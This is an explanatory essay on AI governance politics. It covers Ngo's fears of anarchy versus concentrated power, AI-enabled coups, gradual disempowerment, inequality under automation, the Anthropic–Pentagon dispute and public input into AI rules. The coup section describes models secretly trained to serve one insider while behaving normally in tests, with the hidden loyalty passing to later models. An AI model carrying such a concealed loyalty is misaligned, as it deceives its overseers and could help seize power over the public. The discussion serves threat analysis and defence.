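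He derives a fear about AI from each force. People who worry about individuals becoming too powerful tend to see the risk from AI as anarchy. Making a better biological weapon used to require one of the world's best biologists, but in future perhaps anyone with a chatbot could do it. The natural response is central control over who can build and use AI.

People who worry about bureaucracy tend to see AI risk as concentration of power. A few officials, companies or countries could use AI to influence what everyone else reads and hears, far more flexibly than anyone can by adjusting a social media feed. The natural response is to spread AI widely and develop it openly. Ngo says either fear could be about AIs seizing power as well as people doing so.

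Ngo associates the fear of anarchy with Democrats, East Coast elites and most people who work on AI governance, and the fear of concentration of power with Republicans, West Coast elites and Elon Musk. He thinks both fears are reasonable. As AI gets more powerful, he expects nearly everyone to become an AI safety person of one kind or the other, and he worries that the two camps will end up almost at war.

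Addressing both fears at once is hard. If a government agency must license every powerful model, terrorists will find it harder to get one, but the agency gains power over everybody who wants one. If a company lets anyone download a model, no agency controls it, but terrorists can get it too.

Ngo suggests copying the US Constitution, which was meant to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He argues that the more important AI becomes, the stronger the checks and balances on its regulators should be, and that an agency with a simple veto wouldn't be enough. He doesn't design an alternative, but a legislature could set the safety standard, an independent institute could run the tests and a court could hear appeals, so that no single body could approve a dangerous model or shut down a rival's harmless one.

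He also wants people to think about governing with AI. He says today's tools of government are too weak to control very advanced AI, so people who rely on them end up arguing about whether to stop AI. A government that used AI under strict principles might have better options. It could work far more efficiently and ask an AI for a neutral opinion in a political dispute. Ngo admits he doesn't know what such a system would look like.

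philbert schmittendorf liked the idea of an AI adviser but worried about who would build it, since a government could rig one to produce rigorous-looking arguments for any policy it wanted. This seems to be the main difficulty. Two parties that distrust each other won't accept an AI's opinion as neutral until they trust whoever trained it, and their lack of trust is the reason they need a neutral opinion.

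### The numbers

The most popular reply on the EA Forum, by a commenter called AGB, was mostly about Ngo's growth figures. Ngo had shown a chart and said that US growth was twice as high as European growth over the last 20 years, a difference he attributed basically to regulation. AGB read the chart as showing that the US economy grew by about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the EU's by about 35%. Even before any correction, US growth was therefore about 1.6 times the EU's.

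AGB then pointed out that the US population had grown by about 20% in that time and the EU's by only about 5%. To find out how much the US economy would have grown with Europe's population growth, AGB divided by the one and multiplied by the other:

1.55 / 1.2 × 1.05 = 1.36

That is growth of 36%, almost exactly what Europe managed. Output per person grew by about 29% in both places.

Output per person depends on how much people produce in an hour and how many hours they work. AGB had also said that productivity in the United States, France and Germany had moved closely together. Erich Grunewald replied with sources showing that America had been pulling ahead. According to one, the gap in output per person had stayed about the same since 1995 only because a shrinking gap in employment cancelled out a widening gap in productivity. The Draghi report on Europe's competitiveness attributed 72%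 of the current gap in output per person to productivity and 28% to hours worked.

AGB looked again and found that the sources broadly agree about current productivity but not about past levels. German productivity is between 1% and 8% below the American level, and the EU as a whole is at about 82% of it, because southern and eastern Europe are further behind. One source put the EU at 74% of the US level in the 1990s and another put it at 95%, so Europe has been either catching up or falling behind, depending on the source. A later comment traced the disagreement to the prices used to value old output. Some series use the prices of a later year, which shrinks the apparent value of goods like computer chips that used to be more expensive, while others use the prices of the time.

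So the chart doesn't support Ngo's claim about regulation, though regulation could still have held back European productivity. AGB thought this might be worth investigating in Italy, for example, but doubted that American rules would make Germans much more productive than Americans. Ngo could still argue that a country's global influence comes from its total output, and by that measure America has pulled ahead. But he would then have to discuss births and immigration at least as much as regulation.

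Other figures had problems too. The writer gwern doubted that the financial returns to intelligence had doubled. People in the more recent generation spent longer in education, and students earn little, so a steeper rise in income afterwards might leave the link between IQ and lifetime earnings unchanged. denkenberger asked on LessWrong why other data on US government spending looked so different from Ngo's figure of around 50% of GDP. Ngo replied that the difference between federal and total government spending explained part of the gap, but probably not all of it. By the time he published the transcript, he had marked his claim about the number of government employees as incorrect.

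These corrections weaken the theory of two forces more than the grounds for the two fears. Someone can reasonably fear home-made bioweapons without having a view about the returns to IQ, or fear an AI-assisted dictatorship without knowing how many pages of regulation Congress and the agencies produce. The theory was supposed to explain why different people have different fears, and that explanation is now much less convincing.

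The corrections don't much weaken the general case for studying politics either, because it doesn't depend on European growth rates. Ngo argues that the field has influence, that its influence could do harm, and that avoiding the harm requires knowing how societies work. In another exchange he made a similar point about the movement's record, saying that some of its actions backfired and others succeeded, and that it can learn from both without concluding that it is clueless.

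Slow feedback is a better reason to distrust political analysis, but here readers found the mistakes quickly. AGB replied three days after the talk appeared, and Grunewald challenged part of the reply five days after that. They could do this because statisticians measure growth and productivity. Nobody in either thread proposed a test of Ngo's claim that bureaucracy is "eating the world".

### Who is afraid of concentrated power

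David Mathers, replying on the EA Forum, also questioned Ngo's map of the parties. He said it was easy to imagine the left wing of AI safety becoming worried about concentrated power, if it wasn't already. Left-wing critics of technology have complained for years that a few big companies have unaccountable power, and many of them want to strengthen antitrust law, whose explicit purpose is to break up such power. Their concern extends beyond companies. Many dislike the data company Palantir because of its ties to the security services, and some saw Musk's cost-cutting drive in Washington as an attempt to take personal control of the federal bureaucracy.

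Mathers admitted that almost none of these critics belong to the AI safety community and that most are hostile to it, so Ngo could still be right about the people who now work on AI governance. But Mathers thought the critics might join forces with safety advocates against the AI companies, and anyone forecasting from Ngo's map would miss that. titotal, who mostly reads left-leaning communities outside the rationalist world, reported seeing the same concern in almost all of them.

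Ngo agreed about corporate power but not about state power. He argued that the 2024 election had set insiders against outsiders and that insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. He said the people he knew in AI governance with close ties to government were the most worried about anarchy, but he accepted that this could change.

Even Ngo's description of AI governance drew a partial challenge. A commenter called JWS said that the safety community had needlessly turned advocates of open AI against it by failing to appreciate their fear of concentrated power. Cullen, a lead author of a 2023 paper that proposed licensing the most advanced AI, disagreed. He said that the paper had acknowledged the advocates' arguments, and that his own first main publication in the field was about the danger of too much centralised power. In hindsight, he thought the licensing paper should have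 said more about that danger, but he believed some people would have been furious at any licensing proposal, however politely it was written.

So a person can have both fears and still favour control. Ngo's two camps may differ more over which danger is greater or will come sooner than over what they fear.

Another weakness in the map is that "decentralisation" could mean giving everyone access to a company's model or taking control of the model away from the company, and a voter who wants one may not want the other. This ambiguity came up in an argument about AI art. Larks said that image generators decentralise power, since anyone can now make pictures that once took rare skill. Ozzie Gooen answered that they also give a few companies a lot of control over how people make pictures. Both effects are real, because AI can spread an ability widely while concentrating control over it.

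The sharpest dispute on LessWrong was about Musk. Ngo had said that Musk wanted his company xAI to build a maximally truth-seeking AI and so decentralise control over information. A commenter, Isopropylpod, replied that Musk was exactly the sort of person who gains from centralisation, and pointed to press reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had blocked results accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a new employee. Ngo thought the reports did not show that Musk himself had wanted this. But when another commenter, habryka, offered an even bet that Musk would openly support censoring his critics within a year, Ngo said he basically agreed with habryka's view.

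Ngo then conceded that he should have separated what people say they stand for from what they really want. He wrote that it might be more accurate to say Musk favours decentralisation until he can centralise power himself, though he added that this was probably too cynical. The distinction matters for the whole model because if a party objects to concentrated power mainly when its opponents hold it, its position depends on who won the last election. An analyst who takes that party's platform at face value will then be surprised whenever the government changes hands.

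### The analyst's own politics

Ngo was open about his politics from the start. He told his audience that most of them probably leaned towards fearing anarchy while he leaned the other way, and that he had just posted an argument that a Republican victory would probably be better. In the comments, when Gooen remarked that Ngo's framing matched right-wing talking points, Ngo answered that the simplest explanation was that he was right-wing, "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense".

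Gooen had wondered whether Ngo was posturing to win favour with the new administration. Ngo denied this and said he was willing to lose many listeners if he could change a few people's minds deeply, though he admitted that he also enjoyed being contrarian. He said that pressure to be more careful often killed his motivation to do the work, and that people should discount his views somewhat because of this.

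His mistakes all favoured conclusions that someone with his politics would like: the growth comparison, the number of government employees, the charge that environmentalists caused climate change and the generous account of Musk. This suggests that his politics affected which claims he checked. It doesn't show that the claims were insincere or that an analyst on the left would do better.

Mistakes by left-wing analysts are a particular worry because effective altruists and alignment researchers will probably look harder for errors in a right-wing argument than in one they already agree with. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a LessWrong post written after Trump's victory in 2024, reported that over 98% of those in its survey did not identify as conservative. When a commenter said that nobody would have raised the same worry about a left-winger, Mathers granted that centre-left views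 would get less pushback, but he wasn't sure about views further left. An analyst who shares hardly any of the community's politics may therefore be useful even if he makes more mistakes than average, because he will question what others take for granted.

In July 2025 Ngo published *Applying right wing frames to AGI geo politics*, which defends protectionism, among other ideas. He compares the human economy to a small country that opens its borders to a much larger one. The small country gets richer for a while, but the larger country's companies and products gradually gain power over it, as those run by AIs would over the human economy. Protectionism would slow growth, but he thinks this is acceptable when AI is making people richer anyway and society is already struggling to keep up. Some readers would have preferred that he leave out the political labels.

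One reader asked whether it was necessary to call such ideas right-wing, since the label made discussing them a political statement. Another found the openness refreshing because readers could see where the ideas came from and where to look for more. Ngo said he wanted people to notice that the ideas fit together but could explain this in the text, and he offered to try leaving out the label next time.

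The protectionism argument makes sense without the label. It is also in tension with the talk, which criticized European regulation partly for slow growth. Someone could accept either argument, or both, without supporting Trump. But no analyst can avoid judging which mistakes would be worse. Two people who agree on every fact about a licensing agency may still disagree about whether to support it, because one would rather risk a terrorist attack than a tyranny and the other would rather risk a tyranny.

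Mathers suggested a way to keep an analyst's politics from deciding factual questions. Ngo had planned to pay a few thousand dollars each for good studies of the movement's past mistakes. Mathers worried that Ngo would mostly be paying people to tell him what he already believed, and proposed making payment depend on whether a study shifted the views of people who disagreed with Ngo. Ngo called this a fair complaint and said it was roughly why he hadn't offered the money yet.

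## Concentrated power, democracy and inequality

Ngo ties the fear of concentrated power to one side of American politics, but people can share the fear without accepting his account of the parties. Critch's point that an obedient AI will serve even a user with bad intentions also applies to coups. If a general wants to arrest the members of parliament, a well-aligned system will follow his instructions and help him plan the arrests, even though the country loses its government as a result.

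Power is concentrated when a few people, companies, governments or AI systems can act without effective checks. Some safety researchers worry about this mainly because AI could make it permanent. Past dictators have grown old, quarrelled with their generals and run short of people willing to shoot protesters. A machine police force would have none of these weaknesses. If a small group used one to take permanent control of everyone else's future, that would be an existential catastrophe by the field's definition, even if the machines obeyed orders throughout.

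### Seizing power with obedient machines

Anyone trying to seize a country by force needs other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a plotter no longer needs the consent of the people who do it now.

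The person who uses AI to seize power might already be head of state. He could insist that military AI systems obey him personally and present this as ordinary discipline. Once he had enough of them, he could ignore a court or cancel an election, and no officer could stop him.

He might instead work at an AI company and train its models to secretly serve him while behaving normally in tests. Companies use their models to help build the next ones, so a hidden loyalty could pass to later models and eventually reach the ministries and armies that buy those models.

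A few people might keep the best AI systems to themselves. If a company's internal models were far more capable than anything outsiders could use, its executives could use millions of copies to plan, hack and design weapons.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to let auditors search for secret loyalties, and to give several organisations access to the strongest capabilities. They also want governments to buy from more than one company and to make sure no single person commands enough military AI to take over. Much of this is ordinary technical safety work. A researcher who can find a goal a model has picked up by accident can probably use similar methods to look for one that somebody planted.

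Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, so the concern rests on reasoning and the history of coups without AI. A head of state seems the most plausible leader of one, because he already controls the weapons and only has to use AI to replace the people who operate them. A company executive would need to turn software into physical force without the army noticing, while rival companies might be only months behind.

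Under the proposed refusals, a model has to determine what counts as a coup. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be commander-in-chief, and a model that obeys neither might leave the country undefended. Whoever writes the model's rule for such cases has some power over the army.

### When institutions stop needing people

A society could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep their institutions roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because institutions can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them alive, reasonably well educated and more or less willing to cooperate. Krueger, whose "ditch of danger" concerned a single company's decision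 to deploy, is one of the six authors.

AI could gradually remove the need for people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. As machines do more of the work, the government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it loses a reason to invest in people's education and health. The government automates the police and the army, so there are no longer officers or soldiers who could refuse orders, and it uses surveillance to stop protests before they start. Elections may continue, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

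Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments tax their citizens little and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to anyone else.

They expect something similar in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could get. If AI systems can keep an ideology going by themselves, that limit disappears. Their early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

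In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what governments do. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning each system with its user wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

Governments sometimes look after people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. So legal rights can survive when the state's dependence on people weakens. But neither case involves a state that needs nobody, and no such state has ever existed. Pensioners live in countries that still rely on soldiers and judges, who have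 parents themselves, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still needs its workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable, because a country whose citizens were losing their incomes and influence might become too unstable to keep building data centres, or might elect someone who promised to close them. Kulveit and colleagues reply to a version of this objection, the hope that one institution will correct another, by arguing that influence between institutions works in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

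"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose power to AI systems, but it doesn't show how likely this is, and it acknowledges that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it. Its more modest proposal is to measure the problem, for instance by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. These measurements would give political analysis some of the quick feedback it usually lacks.

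### Workers and owners

A state stops depending on its people's taxes only if most income goes to machines or their owners. The effect on everyone else would depend on whether the concern is poverty, inequality or political power, because these can move in different directions.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, workers get 60 in wages and owners of capital get 40. The richest tenth of the population earn 30% of the wages (18) and own 70% of the capital, which brings them 28. They receive 46 in total, and everyone else receives 54. If AI then doubles output to 200 and wages fall to 40, a fifth of output, the richest tenth get 12 from wages and 112 from capital.

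| | Before | After | After, with a 40% tax on capital income shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Total wages | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Income of the richest tenth | 46 | 124 | 85.6 |
| Income of everyone else | 54 | 76 | 114.4 |
| Share of the richest tenth | 46% | 62% | 43% |

Without the tax, inequality has risen sharply, but everyone else is on average 41% richer. Total wages have fallen by a third, however, so a typical worker who owns nothing has lost a third of her income. About a quarter of people in the United States have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

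Political power has shifted by more than the incomes suggest. The richest tenth used to have less to spend on lobbying, lawsuits and newspapers than everyone else combined, and now they have much more. Workers have also lost leverage, because a strike by everyone outside the richest tenth used to withdraw labour that earned 42 out of 100 and now withdraws labour that earns 28 out of 200.

The tax fixes the first two problems. The share of the richest tenth falls below where it started, and the worker who owns nothing ends up with about twice her original income. But half of what everyone else lives on now comes from a payment that the government could threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state is ceasing to need them.

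Economists disagree about whether wages will fall that far. In the past, production needed both capital and labour. In Trammell and Patel's example, extra hammers are less useful when there aren't enough hands to hold them, but they make each hand more valuable. So when the rich saved and invested more, returns fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check. Robots that can do every job would end this correction, because a new robot doesn't need a worker to operate it.

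Income would then be about as unequal as ownership, or more so. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of public company shares at well over 0.9. They conclude that a steep global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

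In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out what would happen to wages if computers could eventually do all work and computing power grew without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which it can grow without. Under his assumptions about computing, machines take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

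If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the extra computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Workers earn *A* × *H*, so their share of output is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 100, workers get half. If *Q* grows to 900, they get a tenth, although their wages haven't changed. Their share is smaller still if some work is supplementary. Restrepo expects wages to end up higher on average than before such AI existed, but to stop rising with the economy.

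This would weaken workers' bargaining power even if it raised their living standards. Any job people still had would be one that machines could also do or that the economy could grow without. Strikers could make life less pleasant, but they couldn't bring the country to a halt.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain of the gain in wages than Restrepo is. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but workers today are somewhere in between, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo also assumes that people are paid what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this would last if the shareholders of AI companies turned their wealth into overwhelming political power.

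Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that labour's share of income reaches zero only under extreme assumptions, either that people have no advantage left in any task or that capital keeps growing forever. Capital can keep growing only if investors always earn enough to make up for waiting and for the value their machines lose. Rapid progress makes this harder, because a chip that will be obsolete in a few years has to earn back its price quickly. Albrecht thinks capital's share could level off at 60%, 70% or 80%.

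For political purposes, 80% may be enough, since that is the share in the table. Albrecht's objection to the tax is more damaging. While workers still use equipment, a tax that discourages investment lowers their wages, and the table doesn't account for this loss. Suppose the tax cut output by a quarter, to 150. Wages would drop from 40 to 30, but with the payments everyone else would still receive about 86, compared with 76 without the tax. Under these assumptions, the tax still helps most people but makes them even more dependent on the payments.

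Statistics on labour's share of income don't so far settle whether AI is weakening workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that the share was at its lowest level, 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026. Haver Analytics (2026), using a measure that leaves out some taxes and runs only to the first quarter, found that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but that the further fall people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". Kulveit and colleagues, using a third series, describe the share as stable at around 60% for over a century. Researchers studying AI's effect will have to choose a measure in advance and stick to it.

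*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average American wages while reducing labour's share of income, but warns that concentrated wealth could be politically dangerous. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats mass unemployment as uncertain but finds it highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to owners. Employers' plans in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) fit this pattern, since firms that expected to gain financially from automation did not plan to raise wages by nearly as much.

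### Control, access and the prize

Each of Ngo's two remedies, central control and wide access, eases one fear but worsens the other. If advanced AI exists only in a few closely guarded places, anyone who wants to rule needs to capture only those places.

Suppose each organisation with a dangerous system had a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance of at least one misusing its system that year would be about 0.3% with three such organisations and 63% with a thousand.

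That seems to favour control, but the damage one attacker could do differs too. If one of the three tries to take over the country, it may succeed, whereas one of the thousand would face 999 others with similar systems with which to resist. Wide access helps much less against an engineered disease, because having the same AI as the attacker doesn't make anyone immune. The case for restricting access is therefore strongest for abilities that make attack far easier than defence, such as designing pathogens, and weakest for those that help people watch the powerful, such as analysing government accounts.

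Publishing a model also spreads less power than it appears to. Anyone can download it, but a person with one computer can run perhaps one copy, while a company with a data centre can run millions. Davidson and colleagues prefer that several organisations share access to the strongest systems under outside scrutiny. This makes a takeover harder without giving everybody the systems, but only if the organisations don't collude.

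### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government fought over who decides what a military AI system may do. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

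The talks failed, and in February the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop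 it from performing authorised national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Each side had reason to fear the other's power. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would help a government act without people who might refuse an order, the danger Davidson and colleagues describe. A promise to stay within the law protects citizens only as well as the law does. But Anthropic is unelected, and a company that can make part of an army's software refuse to work for good reasons could also do it for bad ones. The majority's worry about hidden changes to Claude resembles the worry about secret loyalties.

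The designation is also a form of power. If a government can shut a company out of defence work for criticising it, as the California judge found, other companies will keep quiet. One supplier's refusal also does little to constrain a government that can buy from another. Congress could settle the underlying question by passing a law that limits surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and voters could replace the legislators who set them.

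### Asking the public to write the rules

Legislatures don't write the detailed rules for how a chatbot behaves. AI companies do, and some have experimented with asking the public.

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote.

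The organisers looked for statements that every group supported. Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a majority can't simply outvote a minority. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. If everyone in one group agrees but only 40% of the other do, it scores 0.40, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree.

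About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

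So a large group of ordinary people can produce rules that work. But the trial shifted very little power to them. Anthropic chose the question, helped decide which statements to merge or drop, and was free to ignore the result. It later added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes, and the company again decided which ones.

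In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who read briefing material, talked in small groups and asked experts questions. Majorities in each country were willing to let chatbots draw on past conversations, or seem human, as long as users knew about it.

None of these trials covered who should own the most powerful systems or whether an army may use them, and none was binding on the company. Ireland has linked public deliberation more closely to decisions. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected members and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. Parliament then considered the question, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum the following year. A government could use the same process to decide on limits for military AI.

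### Should the public decide?

Most people know little about AI, so critics of democratic control doubt that the public can make sensible rules for it. This is a good reason not to hold a vote on whether a particular test can detect deception in a model. It is a weaker reason to keep the public from deciding how much surveillance to accept in exchange for safety from terrorists, because experts in machine learning have no special knowledge of what other people should put up with. Many real decisions involve both technical questions and value judgments. People can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without some idea of how large it is, so it matters whether they are briefed and who writes the briefings.

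Majorities also make mistakes, and the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when they are likely to. If each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each voter's chance drops to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, much less often than a single voter. The calculation also assumes that voters err independently, but those who all get their information from the same few chatbots might make the same mistakes. The risk of majority error is a reason to have constitutional rights that majorities can't easily remove, and elections frequent enough to correct mistakes. It is not a reason to trust a small group, which can be just as wrong and is harder to replace.

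Democracy is also slow. Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, and the referendum took place in May 2018. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time. Legislators can partly deal with this by agreeing on rules in advance and letting an agency act quickly within them. In an emergency, the agency may need wider powers. These should expire unless the legislature renews them, because would-be dictators also seek emergency powers.

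The most serious objection, which comes from within AI safety, is that preventing AI systems from escaping human control should come first, because if they escape there will be no democracy left to protect. A human dictator might at least care about some people, and might one day lose power.

But much of the work to prevent a human power grab also helps prevent an AI takeover, including audits for hidden goals, protection against theft and limits on what any one insider can do. A human power grab could also make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal and couldn't involve many people in checking them without revealing the plot.

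The aims of preventing an AI takeover and preventing concentrated human power conflict over proposals such as merging the leading companies into a single guarded project, which might end the race and leave more time for alignment. Suppose this cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 12% but raised the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 2% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the total danger falls from 22% to 20%, so the project is worthwhile. If the chance of dictatorship rises to 12% instead, the total danger rises to 24%, and the project makes things worse.

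These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Alignment research can help with the first pair. The second pair depends on who would run the project, who could dismiss them and whether they would leave if dismissed. People who distrust the safety community will expect worse numbers there, since its members would probably help run the project.

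## How seeking influence provokes resistance

Outsiders distrust the safety community over much more than plans for a single guarded project. Ngo tried to explain why in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), which he wrote while working at OpenAI. He argues that the AI safety community seeks power more than most movements do, that seeking power provokes resistance, and that the fights will get bigger as AI becomes more important.

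Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. People can do this for entirely unselfish reasons. His examples of power-seeking include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and trying to control how AIs get their values. He also lists favouring job and grant applicants who worry about AI risk, keeping research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the public, and recruiting students, some still at high school.

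He accepts that nobody gets anything done without seeking some influence, but he thinks AI safety seeks more of it than most advocacy groups do. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, and power helps with almost any result. They also believe that time is short and that everyone else will act too late, so many of them want a central plan. The field has also concentrated on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and the risks are abstract.

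These are plausible reasons to expect a difference, but nobody has measured one. Every advocacy group seeks power to some extent. Environmental groups also lobby governments and recruit students, and some want to reorganise whole economies. Ngo's argument would still hold if AI safety is typical, because typical groups also meet resistance. But it would no longer give the field a reason to worry about resistance more than other groups do.

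Ngo thinks the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gathering power, and AI safety has already met several. Critics have attacked the withholding of models from the public and the field's dependence on billionaires. Journalists have portrayed the field as something like a conspiracy, AI ethics researchers have asked whose values the machines will follow, and an "accelerationist" movement has formed around open models. People who react like this often ignore the reasons given for a policy and look at who would gain power from it. Ngo thinks this habit is useful, because people who want power can usually find an argument for having it.

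It makes sense for politicians to ask what a group would gain from helping them. Suppose a senator thinks that half of the groups offering her free expertise want to help the public and half want to help themselves. All of them say they want to help the public, so hearing it gives her no reason to change her estimate. Suppose also that 60% of public-spirited groups would turn down a large donation that came with conditions, but only 10% of selfish groups would. If she sees one group turn down such a donation, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is public-spirited from 50% to about 86%. Until she sees evidence like that, she does better to ask what the group would gain, even though she will sometimes suspect honest people.

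Ngo thinks the field should accept some criticism. He says the importance of bad publicity is easy to overrate, and that avoiding it is often worse than putting up with it. But damage to a reputation builds up, and it encourages "us vs them" thinking, which makes it harder to find out what is true.

Finally, he claims that the results of seeking power will vary more and more. People who took advanced AI seriously early can turn money, time and contacts into much more power later. But as others realise that control of AI is worth having, people who are extremely good at power struggles will compete for it. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude fits this description.

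### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the federal government.

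Many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. Open Philanthropy's 2017 commitment of $30 million to OpenAI made this fear more plausible.

The reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked. Lazzaro also wrote that the fellows were directly influencing AI policy, but gave no example of a fellow changing a provision to suit the funder.

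The fellowship came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had incubated. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon gave its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, helped them find a host and then let them and their hosts decide what to work on. Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. He also said former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of those companies.

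A donor doesn't have to ask for an outcome, though, if it can fund a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and the results partly support this. A later Washington Examiner investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. It counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

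The Examiner also looked for effects on policy. Two fellows had worked on export controls on advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support, and both received offers to stay in government afterwards. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. When the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, his office didn't respond. The investigation therefore showed that fellows had opportunities to influence policy, but not whether Banks's fellow had used them.

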